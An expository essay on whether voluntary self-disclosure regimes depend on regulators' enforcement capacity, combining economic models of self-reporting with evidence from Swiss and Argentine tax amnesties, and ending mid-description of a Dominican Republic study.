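# Whether voluntary disclosure regimes depend on regulators' enforcement capacity

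## Why a violator would report itself, and where enforcement comes in

A voluntary disclosure regime offers lighter treatment to people and firms that report their own violations or failures before the authority finds them. Some regimes are permanent, and others close after a few months. Tax offices use them for people with undeclared foreign accounts, environmental agencies for factories that discover they have broken a rule, and competition authorities for members of price-fixing cartels. The most generous kind is an amnesty, which waives most or all punishment for past violations and is often open only for a limited time.

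Self-reporting appeals to an authority because it costs little and may replace an expensive investigation. But a violator who was never going to be caught gains nothing from a smaller fine, so an authority that cannot find violations on its own may be unable to compensate by inviting confessions. Economists have modelled this problem since the 1980s, mostly for polluters and tax evaders. It now also matters in practice to governments that want AI companies to report their own failures, because those governments have few ways to find out what a company does not report.

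Voluntary disclosure is easy to confuse with mandatory self-reporting, which is a legal duty that it is an offence to breach. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the example of an American statute under which a firm that fails to report a release of hazardous substances risks fines or imprisonment, apart from any penalty for the release. Such duties are common but uneven. A 1990 study cited in *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) found that American state agencies required 84 percent of water polluters to report on themselves, but only 28 percent of air polluters. A reporting duty adds a penalty for staying silent, while a voluntary regime reduces the penalty for violators that come forward, and many legal systems do both.

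Near-miss reporting is meant instead to help others learn from events that came close to causing harm. Pilots and nurses report these events, often when no one has broken a rule. These schemes usually include a safe harbour, which bars the authority from using a report to punish the person who made it.

Enforcement capacity is an authority's ability to detect violations that nobody reports, verify that reports are true and complete, and sanction the violators it has found. An authority can be good at one of these and poor at another. Heyes cites figures from Connecticut, where officials issued notices for about 800 pollution violations in an average year. The state imposed penalties in 21 of those cases, and the average penalty was $221, which works out to less than $6 per known violation.

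A violator deciding whether to report itself must also believe the regulator's promise of leniency. This fourth condition depends more on trust than on enforcement capacity, since a powerful regulator can break that promise as easily as a weak one.

### When reporting pays

In a theory of deterrence that the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968, a would-be violator compares the gain from breaking a rule with the sanction multiplied by the chance of incurring it. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell's *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998), a $4,000 fine with a 25 percent chance of detection deters a risk-neutral person (one who values a gamble at its average outcome) as much as a $10,000 fine with a 10 percent chance, because the average penalty is $1,000 in both cases.

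For disclosure, let p be the detection probability: the chance, as the violator sees it, that the authority finds a violation nobody has reported. Let F be the full sanction that follows and r the reduced sanction for those who report. Silence costs pF on average, and reporting costs r for certain. A risk-neutral violator therefore reports only if

r ≤ pF

Suppose the punishment F is 100. A violator that stays silent faces an expected punishment of 10 if the probability of detection p is 0.1, and 40 if p is 0.4. If the authority offers a reduced punishment of r = 20 for reporting, no violators report in the first case and all of them do in the second. To get a report, the authority would have to forgive at least 90 at p = 0.1, but only at least 60 at p = 0.4. Weak enforcement of the kind seen in Connecticut lowers the effective F. If only one in four detected violations leads to a fine of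 100, the effective F is 25, and a detection probability of 0.4 gives violators no more reason to report than a probability of 0.1 with certain punishment.

So an authority with poor detection can still get reports if it forgives enough. The trouble is what forgiveness does to people who have not yet broken the rule. They know the terms in advance, and they compare their gain with whichever is cheaper, r or pF. Suppose p = 0.4 and r = 20. A firm that would gain 30 from a violation used to abstain, because the expected sanction was 40. Now it can violate, report, pay 20 and keep 10. (An amnesty that people merely expect can have a similar effect.)

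Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to set r equal to pF or slightly below it. Violators then report, and because the expected sanction is unchanged, the same people commit violations as before. Society gains because the authority need not examine those who have confessed, and because violators exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk. A cautious firm facing a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 might pay 12 to avoid it. Where the full sanction includes prison, society also gains because the state can imprison fewer people while the threat still deters violations.

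Self-reporting saves fewer inspections than one might expect. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, 100 of them in violation, and the authority inspects one in ten at random. Without self-reporting, it makes 100 inspections. If all 100 violators report themselves, it can leave them alone but must still inspect the other 900 at the same rate, which takes 90 inspections, a reduction of only a tenth.

Self-reporting depends on those 90. In Kaplow and Shavell's model all violators report, so the remaining inspections are all of innocent firms and find nothing. A budget office seeing this would want to cut inspections, but then p would fall, r would exceed pF, and the reports would stop. The authority therefore has to maintain a threat that it hardly ever carries out. Kaplow and Shavell prove that some enforcement is always worth its cost when self-reporting is available, but not always when it is unavailable.

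How much an authority saves when a violator reports itself also depends on what the authority already knows. If the police know of a crime but not who did it, one confession lets them stop investigating everyone else. By contrast, if a driver told roadside officers in advance about an illegal turn, just as many officers would still be needed to watch the other drivers. Most regulation falls somewhere between these cases, with inspectors who must check each firm to learn whether anything is wrong.

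### Costs that shift the condition

In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, punishment costs nothing. Arun Malik independently published a model in 1993 in which both inspections and sanctions cost money. According to Cohen's summary in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy* (1998), self-reporting lets the authority inspect less often but makes it punish more often, because every report leads to a sanction. Suppose an inspection costs 50, collecting a fine costs 10, and the probability of inspection, p, is 0.1. Nine in ten confessors would otherwise have gone unpunished, so each confession adds 9 in expected collection costs. It saves only 5 in expected inspection costs, which leaves the authority 4 worse off.

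These schemes also need a considerably heavier penalty for a violation the authority discovers than for one a firm reports. For a firm to report, the penalty for a discovered violation, F, must be at least r/p, where r is the penalty for a reported violation and p is the probability of detection. If r is 20, F must be at least 50 when p = 0.4 and 200 when p = 0.1. Statutes often cap fines well below these levels, and a firm cannot pay more than it owns. An authority with weak detection therefore needs the strongest sanctions but may lack the legal power to impose them.

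Two of the models seem to disagree about whether costly inspections make self-reporting more attractive. Malik found that they do. Friesen (2000), in *Creating Incentives for Industry Self-Policing*, found that when inspections are expensive relative to the damage from violations, encouraging firms to police themselves is not worth it, because maintaining a credible threat costs too much. The results appear to differ because the models start from different assumptions. Malik holds the firm's effort to control pollution fixed, so the authority must pay for enforcement either way and saves money on each inspection it avoids. In Friesen's model, the authority may leave the violations alone. Self-reporting can stretch the budget of an authority already committed to enforcing a rule, but it is a poor reason to start enforcing a rule the authority cannot afford to enforce.

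A violator that reports usually has to put things right, at a cost c, as well as pay the reduced sanction r. Assume that a violator whom the authority catches must also pay c. Reporting then costs r + c, and silence costs p(F + c). With F = 100, c = 20 and p = 0.4, silence costs 48, so the authority can charge reporters up to 28. With p = 0.1, silence costs 12, which is less than the repair alone, so even a complete waiver of the sanction would not induce a report. The authority would have to pay for one. In *How to make firms disclose environmental violations*, De Véricourt, Sun and Wang (2018) in effect propose this, with rewards for reporting that decline between one inspection and the next. Their scheme still includes inspections.

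The need for repair can also justify great leniency. In *Truth or Consequences?* (1996), John Livernois and C. J. McKenna model a firm whose pollution-control equipment can stop working and who must restart it if it reports the failure. A heavy fine for the failure discourages reports and leaves more equipment out of operation. Under plausible conditions, they find, a lower fine for noncompliance produces more compliance, and the cheapest policy is to set that fine at zero while still punishing firms that don't report failures. This argument applies much better to breakdowns than to calculated fraud, where a zero fine would let offenders avoid paying anything for the offence by confessing.

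Violators can also spend money on staying hidden. Heyes describes factories that could set up clean but redundant areas to mislead inspectors, or buy surrounding land to keep remote sensors at a distance. Suppose a violator facing p = 0.4 can halve that probability by spending 5 on concealment. Silence now costs 5 + 20 = 25 instead of 40, so the authority must drop r to 25 to get a report. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, concludes that people who report do not waste money on hiding, which sometimes lets the authority deter violations with less effort.

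Real violators also differ in how likely they are to be caught, so a single p does not describe them all. Kaplow and Shavell offer three explanations for why some violators do not report: the discount may be too small, people may underestimate the threat or not know they have broken a rule, and some may know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. The third matters most for interpreting the evidence. With F = 100 and r = 20, only violators whose own detection probability exceeds 0.2 report, so the authority hears from the people it was most likely to catch anyway. It can therefore receive many reports even when almost none come from the violators who are hardest to detect.

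### Partial reports, and reports that invite trouble

A violator can also confess to something small and hide the rest, though the discussion so far has assumed a full confession. *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (Harford, 1987) is an early treatment in which a firm chooses both how much to pollute and how much of that pollution to report. Kaplow and Shavell work out how often the authority must check each kind of report for people to report honestly.

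Suppose the maximum sanction is 100, a grave violation costs a truthful reporter 40, and a minor one costs 10. A grave violator who reports nothing risks 100, so the authority must inspect silent firms with probability 0.4 to make that gamble as costly as the truth. A grave violator who admits only to the minor offence pays 10 up front and risks the remaining 90. To bring the expected total to 40, the authority must check with probability

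(40 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 1/3

People who confess to something minor need checking almost as often as people who confess to nothing. Only those who admit to the worst category of violation can go unchecked, because they can't be understating what they did. If an authority accepts minor confessions without checking them, grave violators can confess to something minor and face a penalty of only 10. Verification therefore deserves separate treatment from detection.

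Checking reports can also discourage firms from reporting, however, because the authority learns from a report where to look. In Friesen's model, the authority inspects at different rates after a report and after silence, and an inspection is more likely to succeed if the firm has already audited itself, since the audit leaves documents behind. American firms have worried that prosecutors would use such documents as a guide to their violations. A firm that fears what it might find may decide not to look for violations at all.

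The same worry can be modelled as doubt that the authority will keep its promise. Suppose a violator thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the authority will honour an offer of r = 20, and otherwise expects the full 100, since the report has already proved the case. The expected penalty for reporting is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28, so reporting is worthwhile only if p is at least 0.28, compared with 0.2 for a trusted promise. A 10 percent chance of a broken promise therefore has the same effect as raising r by 40 percent.

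### One capacity, two outcomes

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority sets a fixed probability of detection, p. Many real authorities have something closer to a fixed number of investigators, so p depends on how many violators stay silent. For example, suppose there are 100 violators and the authority can carry out 10 investigations. The full sanction is 100, and the reduced sanction for violators who report themselves is 20. This example assumes that the authority knows whom to suspect and that every investigation succeeds.

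If none of the 100 violators reports, the regulator's 10 investigations give each a 0.1 probability of detection. Staying silent then has an expected cost of 10, while reporting costs 20, so everyone stays silent. If 60 report, the same 10 investigations are spread over the remaining 40, which raises the probability to 0.25 and the expected cost of silence to 25. Once more than 50 have reported, the probability for the rest exceeds 0.2 and reporting costs less than silence. Each further report then raises the probability of detection for those who are still silent.

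| Violators who have reported | p for the rest, if reports need no checking | Average cost of silence | p for the rest, if every ten reports use up one investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.14 | 14 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 25 | 0.10 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.10 |

The same ten investigators can therefore result in all violators reporting or none, depending on what violators expect of one another. An authority that receives no reports might change this by temporarily investigating more. With 21 investigations instead of 10, p starts at 0.21, and even the first violator to consider reporting is better off doing so. If violators then come to expect one another to report, the authority can go back to 10 investigations. It could also cut r below 10, though this would weaken deterrence, as described above.

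The last column of the table shows that the good outcome is fragile, because verifying reports and detecting silent violators take up the same staff. If every ten reports use up one investigation, say because the authority checks a tenth of them, then 50 reports use up five investigations and leave five for the 50 violators who stay silent. The detection probability stays at 0.1 however many people report, and the good outcome disappears.

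The result depends even more on the assumption that the authority knows whom to suspect. If the 100 violators are mixed in with 900 law-abiding firms that look just like them, 10 investigations make p only 0.01 at the start. Even after 99 violators have reported, the last one is hidden among 900 innocent firms and faces a probability of about 0.011, so no wave of confessions can build. A wave requires information that separates likely violators from everyone else. This often comes from third-party reporting, in which someone else, such as a bank, sends the authority information about a person or firm. With such information, a few investigators can do more for a disclosure regime than a large staff picking names at random.

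### Other reasons to report

People also report for reasons that have little to do with the regulator. Some think it is right, and some want a reputation for candour with customers, investors or the regulator itself. Others report because pooled reports help everyone avoid the same mistake, which is the reasoning behind near-miss schemes.

There is evidence that such motives matter. Heyes notes that when economists estimate how reporting responds to enforcement and then set enforcement to zero, the equation typically still predicts some reporting. This is only suggestive, because few, if any, of the firms in the data ever operated without enforcement. Compliance in general raises a similar puzzle, since it can be high even when fines are low. Cohen reports that the median administrative fine from the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1995 was between $5,000 and $10,000, while compliance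 in the pulp and paper industry averaged 75 percent in the early 1980s. Bad records may explain part of the puzzle. Cohen cites a 1979 government audit which found that only 200 of 921 pollution sources recorded as compliant actually were. He also cites survey evidence that small producers of hazardous waste greatly overestimate their chance of an inspection. The reporting condition depends on what firms believe that chance to be, so an authority with an undeserved reputation for vigilance may still receive reports for some time.

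A violator may also fear exposure by others, a motive that depends only partly on the regulator. A disgruntled employee, a journalist or an accomplice can reveal a violation without any inspection. Angelucci and Han model firms whose employees can report their own misconduct in return for a lower sanction, and find that the authority can then deter more without auditing more often. For the firm, an employee who might talk raises the probability of detection just as an inspector would. But violators usually fear exposure because a penalty follows it, so exposure by others replaces the regulator's detection but not its sanctions. The exception is a firm that mainly fears how its customers will react.

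These explanations imply different patterns of reporting. If violators report because they fear the regulator, reports should rise when detection improves, and rise most among those whom the improvement exposes. A difference-in-differences analysis can test this by comparing the change in reports from an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. If the motive is conscience, there is no reason for the two groups to diverge. Frightened violators should also come forward just before an inspection or a transfer of data. The size of the discount should matter little to people who report out of duty. If the motive is reputation, reports should be more common where the authority publishes them than where it keeps them confidential. If the motive is learning, people should keep reporting events for which nobody could have punished them, as long as they see the information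 used.

A rise in reports after a crackdown is limited evidence that enforcement prompts disclosure, because publicity about the crackdown also tells people that the rule and the offer of leniency exist, and the number of violations may have changed too. A better test would be to send the same letter about the offer to firms in two similar industries and announce inspections in only one.

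## Switzerland: one amnesty before and after foreign banks began reporting

Switzerland offers a fairly clean test of the reporting condition because the penalty for people who reported themselves stayed at zero while the chance that the authorities would find a foreign account rose sharply. Since January 2010, Swiss taxpayers have been able to disclose hidden wealth and income once in their lives without a fine or prosecution. They still owe up to ten years of back taxes, with interest. To qualify, they must come forward before any tax authority knows of the evasion, help officials calculate the debt, and make a serious effort to pay it. An evader who is caught owes the same back taxes plus a penalty of 33 to 300 percent of those taxes, usually 100 percent.

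The most detailed evidence comes from *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information*, by the economist Enea Baselgia (2023). The paper combines disclosure figures from the cantons (the 26 regions that administer personal taxes) with individual tax records from the canton of Bern, which has about an eighth of the Swiss population.

Even with the whole penalty waived, someone who owes 100 in back taxes and interest pays 100 by reporting. Staying silent costs 200 if the authorities find the money and nothing if they don't, so reporting is cheaper on average only if the probability of detection is above 0.5. Before 2010, people who came forward also paid a penalty of 20 percent of the back taxes, which put the threshold at 0.6, and hardly anyone came forward. Fear of prosecution lowers these thresholds, but the extra tax people pay in later years once they have reported raises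 them.

The actual probability was almost certainly much lower. Outside criminal cases, Swiss banks tell the Swiss tax authorities nothing about their customers. The federal government withholds 35 percent of interest and dividends from Swiss sources and refunds it to people who declare the asset, but an investor can avoid the withholding by buying, say, shares in a Luxembourg fund. Auditors in Bern look for changes in wealth that a taxpayer's income cannot explain. Between 2008 and 2020 they caught 3,093 evaders in a canton with about 800,000 adult taxpayers.

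### What the foreign banks report

Under the automatic exchange of information, banks report foreign residents' accounts to the tax authority of the country where they operate, which sends the details to the customers' home countries every year. The reports include the customer's name, tax number, balance and account income. Banks must also identify the real owners of accounts held through shell companies and trusts. Earlier treaties provided information only on request, so a tax authority had to suspect a particular person before it could ask.

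G20 finance ministers endorsed automatic exchange in 2013. Switzerland's agreements with the EU countries and several others took effect in January 2017, agreements with another 41 countries followed a year later, and the first data arrived in September 2018. Accounts that Swiss residents hold at Swiss banks remain secret from the Swiss authorities. The exchange therefore strengthened enforcement capacity only by improving the detection of financial accounts abroad.

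The written terms of the amnesty did not change, but the exchange set a deadline for using it, because the foreign data would eventually reveal the evasion to the authorities. PwC's *Auswirkungen des AIA auf Selbstanzeigen* (2018), a guide for taxpayers, explains that the Federal Tax Administration took the position in September 2017 that it would treat an account as known no later than 30 September of the year in which the relevant country first sent data. The owner of an undeclared German account had until 30 September 2018, and the owner of one in Liechtenstein had a year longer.

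The cantons decide how long to accept penalty-free disclosures, and they disagreed. *Straflose Selbstanzeige im Spannungsfeld mit dem automatischen Informationsaustausch* (Villard, 2018) lists 15 cantons that kept the offer open until at least the federal date and ten that guaranteed it only until the end of 2017. Schwyz, the strictest, stopped accepting penalty-free disclosures of EU accounts at the end of 2016, reasoning that anyone who came forward later did so out of fear of discovery. Zurich, the most lenient, accepted disclosures until an official had found the discrepancy.

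Evaders thus faced a higher chance of detection and an approaching deadline at the same time. A deadline can produce a surge by bringing forward disclosures that people would have made later. If that explained the surge, disclosures should have dropped below their normal level afterwards. In Bern they had fallen back to that level by 2020 but not below it, which suggests that people would not otherwise have made most of the extra disclosures, although two years is a short time to look for a dip.

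### Estimating the effect

Baselgia uses a difference-in-differences comparison to estimate how many people the exchange led to disclose. The affected group is people in Bern who disclosed their own hidden wealth, and the control group is heirs who declared wealth that a dead relative had hidden. These heirs owe three years of back taxes and no penalty. Disclosures of Swiss accounts would have been a more natural control group, since the exchange left those accounts secret, but the records do not show where the money was.

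The comparison is valid if the exchange did not change how many heirs came forward, and if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The first condition probably holds, because a death fixes the timing of an heir's decision, and all the heirs must agree to keep the money hidden, since any one of them can declare it. If the exchange did frighten some heirs into declaring, the estimated effect is too low. The two groups followed the same trend before the G20's announcement in 2013, but the amnesty was then only three years old, so this is limited evidence for the second condition.

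Ordinary disclosures in Bern rose from 545 in 2015 to 3,768 in 2017, while the number of heirs' cases barely changed. Baselgia attributes 68.7 percent of Bern's participants from 2010 to 2020, and 52.7 percent of the wealth they disclosed, to the exchange.

Nationwide, 155,658 taxpayers, almost 3 percent of the total, disclosed at least CHF 66.4 billion, or about a tenth of annual GDP. (A Swiss franc was worth roughly a US dollar.) They paid CHF 5.6 billion in back taxes. If Bern's shares hold for the whole country, the exchange accounts for about 107,000 participants and CHF 35.2 billion. Bern is more rural than Switzerland as a whole and has fewer foreign residents, so Baselgia thinks the exchange may have had a larger effect elsewhere. Baselgia (2025), a revision of the same working paper, gives the same number of participants but raises the wealth attributed to the exchange to CHF 42.3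 billion, over 6 percent of GDP.

Based on the 2023 figures, the people the exchange brought in had hidden an average of about CHF 330,000, compared with about CHF 640,000 for the other participants. The exchange was better at increasing the number of disclosures than at reaching the largest fortunes.

Swiss banks, which had already faced legal action in the United States, may also have pushed some customers into the amnesty. MLL News' *Voluntary disclosures*, a Swiss law firm's notice to clients, describes how large banks had begun asking certain customers living in Switzerland, such as the owners of offshore companies or trusts, to prove that they had declared their money. The banks could close or block the accounts of those who failed to. Baselgia found no direct evidence of how common such pressure was. If it brought in many people, the method would wrongly attribute their disclosures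 to foreign reporting, because most of them would be living account holders and not heirs.

Participants kept complying for as long as Baselgia could follow them. He compared each one with taxpayers of similar age, income and true wealth, which includes any wealth disclosed later. Participants' reported wealth rose by more than 50 percent when they entered the amnesty and was still close to that level three years later. It should have fallen back if they had hidden the money again or moved it into legal tax shelters. Their reported income rose by about 8 percent and their tax payments by about 12 percent. But most participants joined when foreign banks were about to start reporting every year, and an auditor who has already seen an account can ask where the money went if it disappears. We therefore cannot tell from this result whether these people would stay honest without that pressure.

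### Who came forward, and who did not

Baselgia estimates that three in ten participants, or nearly 49,000 people, would have come forward without the exchange. Disclosures in Bern rose in 2010, when the penalty for reporting fell from 20 percent to zero but detection was still weak, so leniency had some effect without much enforcement. Few of these people can have thought they had an even chance of getting caught, so money alone probably does not explain their decision. Some may have wanted to invest their undeclared money openly or borrow against it, and others may have had a bad conscience.

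Other people reported assets that the exchange did not cover. Foreign banks report only financial accounts, but a fairly large number of participants in Bern disclosed real estate outside the canton in 2017 and, to a lesser extent, in 2018. Most were moderately wealthy, between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the wealth distribution. Baselgia suspects that they misunderstood what the exchange covered, and advisers and the press may have encouraged the mistake. PwC gave undeclared real estate in a partner country as an example of an asset that the authorities were now more likely to discover, and Swissinfo's *Tax amnesty ends for undeclared EU assets* reported that owners of property abroad had to declare it by the September deadline.

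Some taxpayers may also have disclosed real estate out of calculation, because a disclosure has to be complete and a taxpayer can make only one without a penalty. Someone with an exposed bank account and a secret holiday home therefore had good reason to declare both. But the same reasoning should apply to rich people, and Baselgia finds no such real estate disclosures among the wealthiest tenth, so confusion probably played some part.

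Participation rose less among the rich than among the moderately wealthy:

| Position in Bern's wealth distribution | Took part, 2010–2012 | Took part, 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 50th to 90th percentile | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 90th to 99th percentile | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Top 1 percent | 2.0% | 4.2% |

After adjusting for the extra year in the second period, participation rose more than fivefold in the first group but only about 1.6-fold in the top 1 percent. The top 1 percent's share of all disclosed wealth fell from about 60 percent before 2017 to about 30 percent afterwards. The richest 0.01 percent who took part between 2010 and 2020 disclosed about 12 percent of their wealth on average, compared with 43 percent for participants between the 50th and 90th percentiles.

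The most likely explanation is that rich evaders can pay for better concealment, so the exchange raised their risk of detection by less. Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, found that bank clients at greater risk of being reported closed their accounts in advance, which may have kept them out of the data. Other explanations are possible. Some large holders seem to have acted early, since the amount of wealth disclosed in Bern began to climb soon after the 2013 announcement, before the number of participants did. Rich people may also have less to hide if they can lower their taxes legally. Baselgia treats the evidence about the wealthiest people as suggestive, because nobody knows how much wealth they still hide.

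The authorities' audits were even less effective among the richest taxpayers. The richest 1 percent in Bern held 37.7 percent of all taxable wealth and 45.9 percent of the wealth disclosed in the amnesty, but only 24.9 percent of the hidden wealth that auditors found. Auditors caught the richest 0.01 percent more than six times as often as people between the 50th and 90th percentiles, but the sums they uncovered were negligible compared with what the richest 0.01 percent owned. Baselgia's comparison suggests that auditors are better at finding undeclared income, such as wages, than hidden assets.

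### Data from third parties, and a very low starting point

Switzerland gained third-party data rather than more inspectors. A foreign bank's report names the person and the account, so an official only has to compare it with a tax return. The same approach could work wherever a third party already holds the records, as cloud providers do for much of the computing power AI developers use.

Disclosures in Bern peaked in 2017, before the first reports from foreign banks reached Switzerland in September 2018. MLL News doubted that every country would deliver on time and pointed out that officials would still need to check the data, yet the firm advised clients not to risk missing the deadline. A credible announcement was enough to make evaders come forward before the authorities had matched any accounts. Cantons could not finish processing all the disclosures in the year people filed them, and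 by February 2023 they had passed only 116,485 of the decade's disclosures on to the federal office that counts them.

Baselgia cautions that the effect was probably so large because Switzerland started with no third-party reporting. He expects the results to be more informative for developing countries, where tax enforcement is often weak, than for rich countries whose banks and employers already report to the tax office.

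Evidence from Germany supports this caution. *International tax evasion, state purchases of confidential bank data and voluntary disclosures* (Bethmann and Kvasnicka, 2026) studies North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous German state, which bought ten sets of leaked Swiss bank data between 2010 and 2014. News of the purchases led to a surge in voluntary disclosures. But disclosures involving Swiss banks hardly changed when the automatic exchange took effect in Switzerland in 2017, averaging 38.5 a month in the second half of 2016 and 40.2 in the first half of 2017. Many of the evaders who feared detection had probably come forward already. Six months is a short period, but disclosures in Bern rose strongly in the same year.

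The Dutch amnesty shows how much the penalty and timing also matter. The Netherlands changed the penalty for people who disclosed offshore accounts several times while information from abroad gradually improved. Leenders, Lejour and colleagues (2020) count 27,710 participants between 2002 and 2018 in *Offshore Tax Evasion and Wealth Inequality*. There was no penalty until the end of 2009, yet only 234 people took part in 2006 and 244 in 2007, when Dutch officials still received little information about offshore accounts. In 2009, with a penalty about to begin and Belgium about to start sending account data, the number rose to 6,324. It fell to 256 in 2012, when participants paid a penalty of up to 30 percent, and reached 10,716 in 2014, when a second penalty-free period ended in June.

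More than 60 percent of Dutch participants came forward in 2009 and 2014. Complete leniency had attracted few people while detection was weak and the offer had no end date. Even as detection improved, many evaders waited until disclosure was about to become more expensive. Part of the Swiss surge may likewise reflect the September 2018 deadline, though Switzerland had a deadline only because the foreign data were about to arrive.

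## Argentina: three tax amnesties with different results

Argentina ran three tax amnesties within about seven years. Relative to GDP, the third revealed about 16 times as much wealth as the first and about 40 times as much as the second. Both the amnesty terms and detection changed in Argentina, whereas Switzerland kept its terms fixed while detection improved.

Argentina has taxed personal wealth since 1991, and residents who owe the tax must declare their assets at home and abroad every year. Tax returns therefore show whether an amnesty changed what people reported. By one estimate, Argentines' offshore wealth equaled 36.5 percent of GDP in 2007, nearly four times the world average. Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo (2025), in *Revealing 21% of GDP in Hidden Assets*, use two decades of tax statistics to compare the three amnesties.

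| | 2009 | 2013–15 | 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Cristina Fernández de Kirchner | Cristina Fernández de Kirchner | Mauricio Macri |
| Highest penalty, as a share of the assets declared | 8% | 0% | 15% |
| Information from abroad | No exchange agreements | None until October 2014, then a commitment to start automatic exchange by September 2017 | The same commitment, plus agreements with Uruguay, Chile, Switzerland, Brazil and the United States |
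| Participants | 35,000 | 16,000 | 255,000 |
| Assets revealed, as a share of GDP | 1.3% | 0.5% | 21% |

The third amnesty ran from August 2016 to March 2017. Participants declared US$117 billion, four-fifths of it abroad, and paid US$9.5 billion in penalties, or 1.8 percent of GDP. The number of wealth tax returns listing foreign assets rose from 28,816 in 2015 to 118,368 in 2016. Nearly all of the newly declared wealth came through the amnesty rather than through quiet disclosure, in which people start complying without admitting past violations. The two earlier amnesties had no noticeable effect on the number of people declaring assets.

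### The cheapest offer attracted the fewest people

In 2016 the tax agency advertised the amnesty with the example of a property worth 3 million pesos that the owner had not declared for five years. The owner would pay 150,000 pesos for coming forward, or 6 million if caught. On those figures, reporting is cheaper on average if the probability of detection is above 2.5 percent. Large holdings of other assets carried a penalty of 10 percent, or 15 percent from January 2017, which raises the threshold to 5 or 7.5 percent if the sanction for being caught is the same. The Swiss threshold was 50 percent, mainly because Switzerland still collected back taxes, while Argentina forgave them.

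By this reasoning, the 2013–15 amnesty should have attracted almost everyone, because it charged no penalty. Its other terms probably explain why it did not. Participants paid nothing if they put their money into three designated Treasury securities, and those investments came to 0.5 percent of GDP, about as much as the whole amnesty revealed. An evader with dollars abroad would thus have exchanged them for a claim on the Argentine government, at a time when currency controls limited access to dollars. Evaders also had no reason to hurry, because the government extended the amnesty's original three-month term nine times.

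The amnesties also differed in what people declared. Almost everything declared in 2013–15 seems to have been currency and bank deposits. In the 2016 amnesty, people declared 12 times as much in currency and bank deposits as in the earlier one, but 40 times as much in total.

Declaring an asset also meant paying wealth tax on it in later years, at rates of up to 1.25 percent under the rules in force until 2015. Macri's government cut the rate to 0.75 percent for 2016, 0.5 percent for 2017 and 0.25 percent for 2018, and proposed abolishing the tax in 2019. Someone declaring US$1 million could therefore expect to pay at most about US$15,000 in wealth tax over three years, compared with up to US$37,500 at the old top rate. Macri had also lifted the currency controls in December 2015. The 2016 amnesty had the highest penalty of the three, but it may have been the cheapest for evaders once later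 costs are included.

### How much of the difference was detection?

Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo give several reasons for the 2016 amnesty's success. The threat of detection had become more credible because Argentina was signing agreements with the countries where its residents kept their money, and the Panama Papers, a leak of documents from a Panamanian law firm, had recently appeared. Wealth-tax cuts made disclosure less costly. Taxpayers who had already complied were exempt from the wealth tax for three years, which made the amnesty look less unfair. The revenue went to pensioners, wealthy Argentines trusted the new government, and the tax agency promoted the scheme heavily, with video tutorials and a phone app for calculating the penalty.

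They call information exchange "likely the most salient factor" behind the foreign disclosures. This is a judgement rather than an estimate, since they acknowledge that their method cannot isolate the effect of any one part and that the parts probably reinforced one another. An earlier version of the paper, Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo (2022), listed the tax incentives first and the information agreements second.

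As evidence, they point out that 86 percent of the money in disclosed foreign bank accounts was in the United States, Switzerland and Uruguay, all of which signed agreements with Argentina in 2016. But these were also popular places for Argentines to keep money. To show that the agreements mattered, one would need to know how much people had hidden in each country and compare the shares they disclosed.

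Comparing foreign with domestic assets is more informative because the advertising, the wealth-tax cuts and the new president were the same for both, but detection improved only for foreign assets. Between 2015 and 2016, declared foreign assets rose by 311 percent and declared domestic assets by 13 percent. This fits the detection explanation, although Argentines may have had much less left to declare at home, where a house or a car is hard to hide.

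However, greater exposure through automatic exchange cannot explain the rise in declared foreign real estate, which automatic exchange does not cover. Declared foreign real estate rose by 1,044 percent, compared with 366 percent for stocks and 344 percent for deposits and currency. The comparison is imperfect because foreign real estate started from a low base and carried a penalty of only 5 percent.

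Much of the other wealth was not very exposed either. Participants declared domestic assets worth more than 3 percent of GDP, though domestic enforcement had not changed. They also declared large sums in the United States, which reports an account's income to partner countries but not its balance. Domestic assets, foreign real estate and American financial holdings made up about half of everything declared. Some of these owners may have overestimated what the agreements covered, as some Swiss taxpayers seem to have done. Others may have come forward for the tax cuts or because they wanted to use their money openly.

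Argentina signed its five agreements between September and December 2016, while the amnesty was open. The agency collected 61 percent of the penalties in December, but that was also the last month before the top rate rose from 10 to 15 percent. Revenue fell by more than 90 percent in January and partly recovered in March, just before the amnesty closed. Participants clearly responded to deadlines, but the timing does not show why they chose to report at all.

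The richest Argentines also responded more strongly than the richest taxpayers in Bern. The top 0.1 percent of adults more than doubled their declared assets and accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total increase. Offshore wealth belongs mostly to the very rich in both countries, so that alone does not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that Macri's package offered wealthy people a lower tax bill and came from a government they trusted, while the Swiss information exchange only made hiding assets riskier.

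In Argentina, the package worked, but a zero penalty without credible detection and attractive terms did not. The three amnesties do not show what the information agreements would have achieved alone.

### Believing in detection before it exists

In 2016, Argentina still had little actual ability to find foreign accounts. The exchange of data did not begin until 2018, the tax agency then made little use of the data, and prosecutions for offshore evasion have been negligible compared with the sums people disclosed. The Panama Papers exposed few Argentines directly, linking them to only 254 entities, about a seventh of the number linked to Colombians. Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo conclude that the perceived threat of future enforcement was probably the main motive for disclosing, though they have no direct evidence of what evaders believed.

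In *Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties*, Gil, Holz and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether beliefs alone can change behaviour. They ran an experiment with the Dominican Republic's tax authority during an amnesty that opened in 2020. Taxpayers could settle debts the authority knew about for 70 percent of their value, and undeclared debts by paying 3.5 percent of their average declared net revenue.

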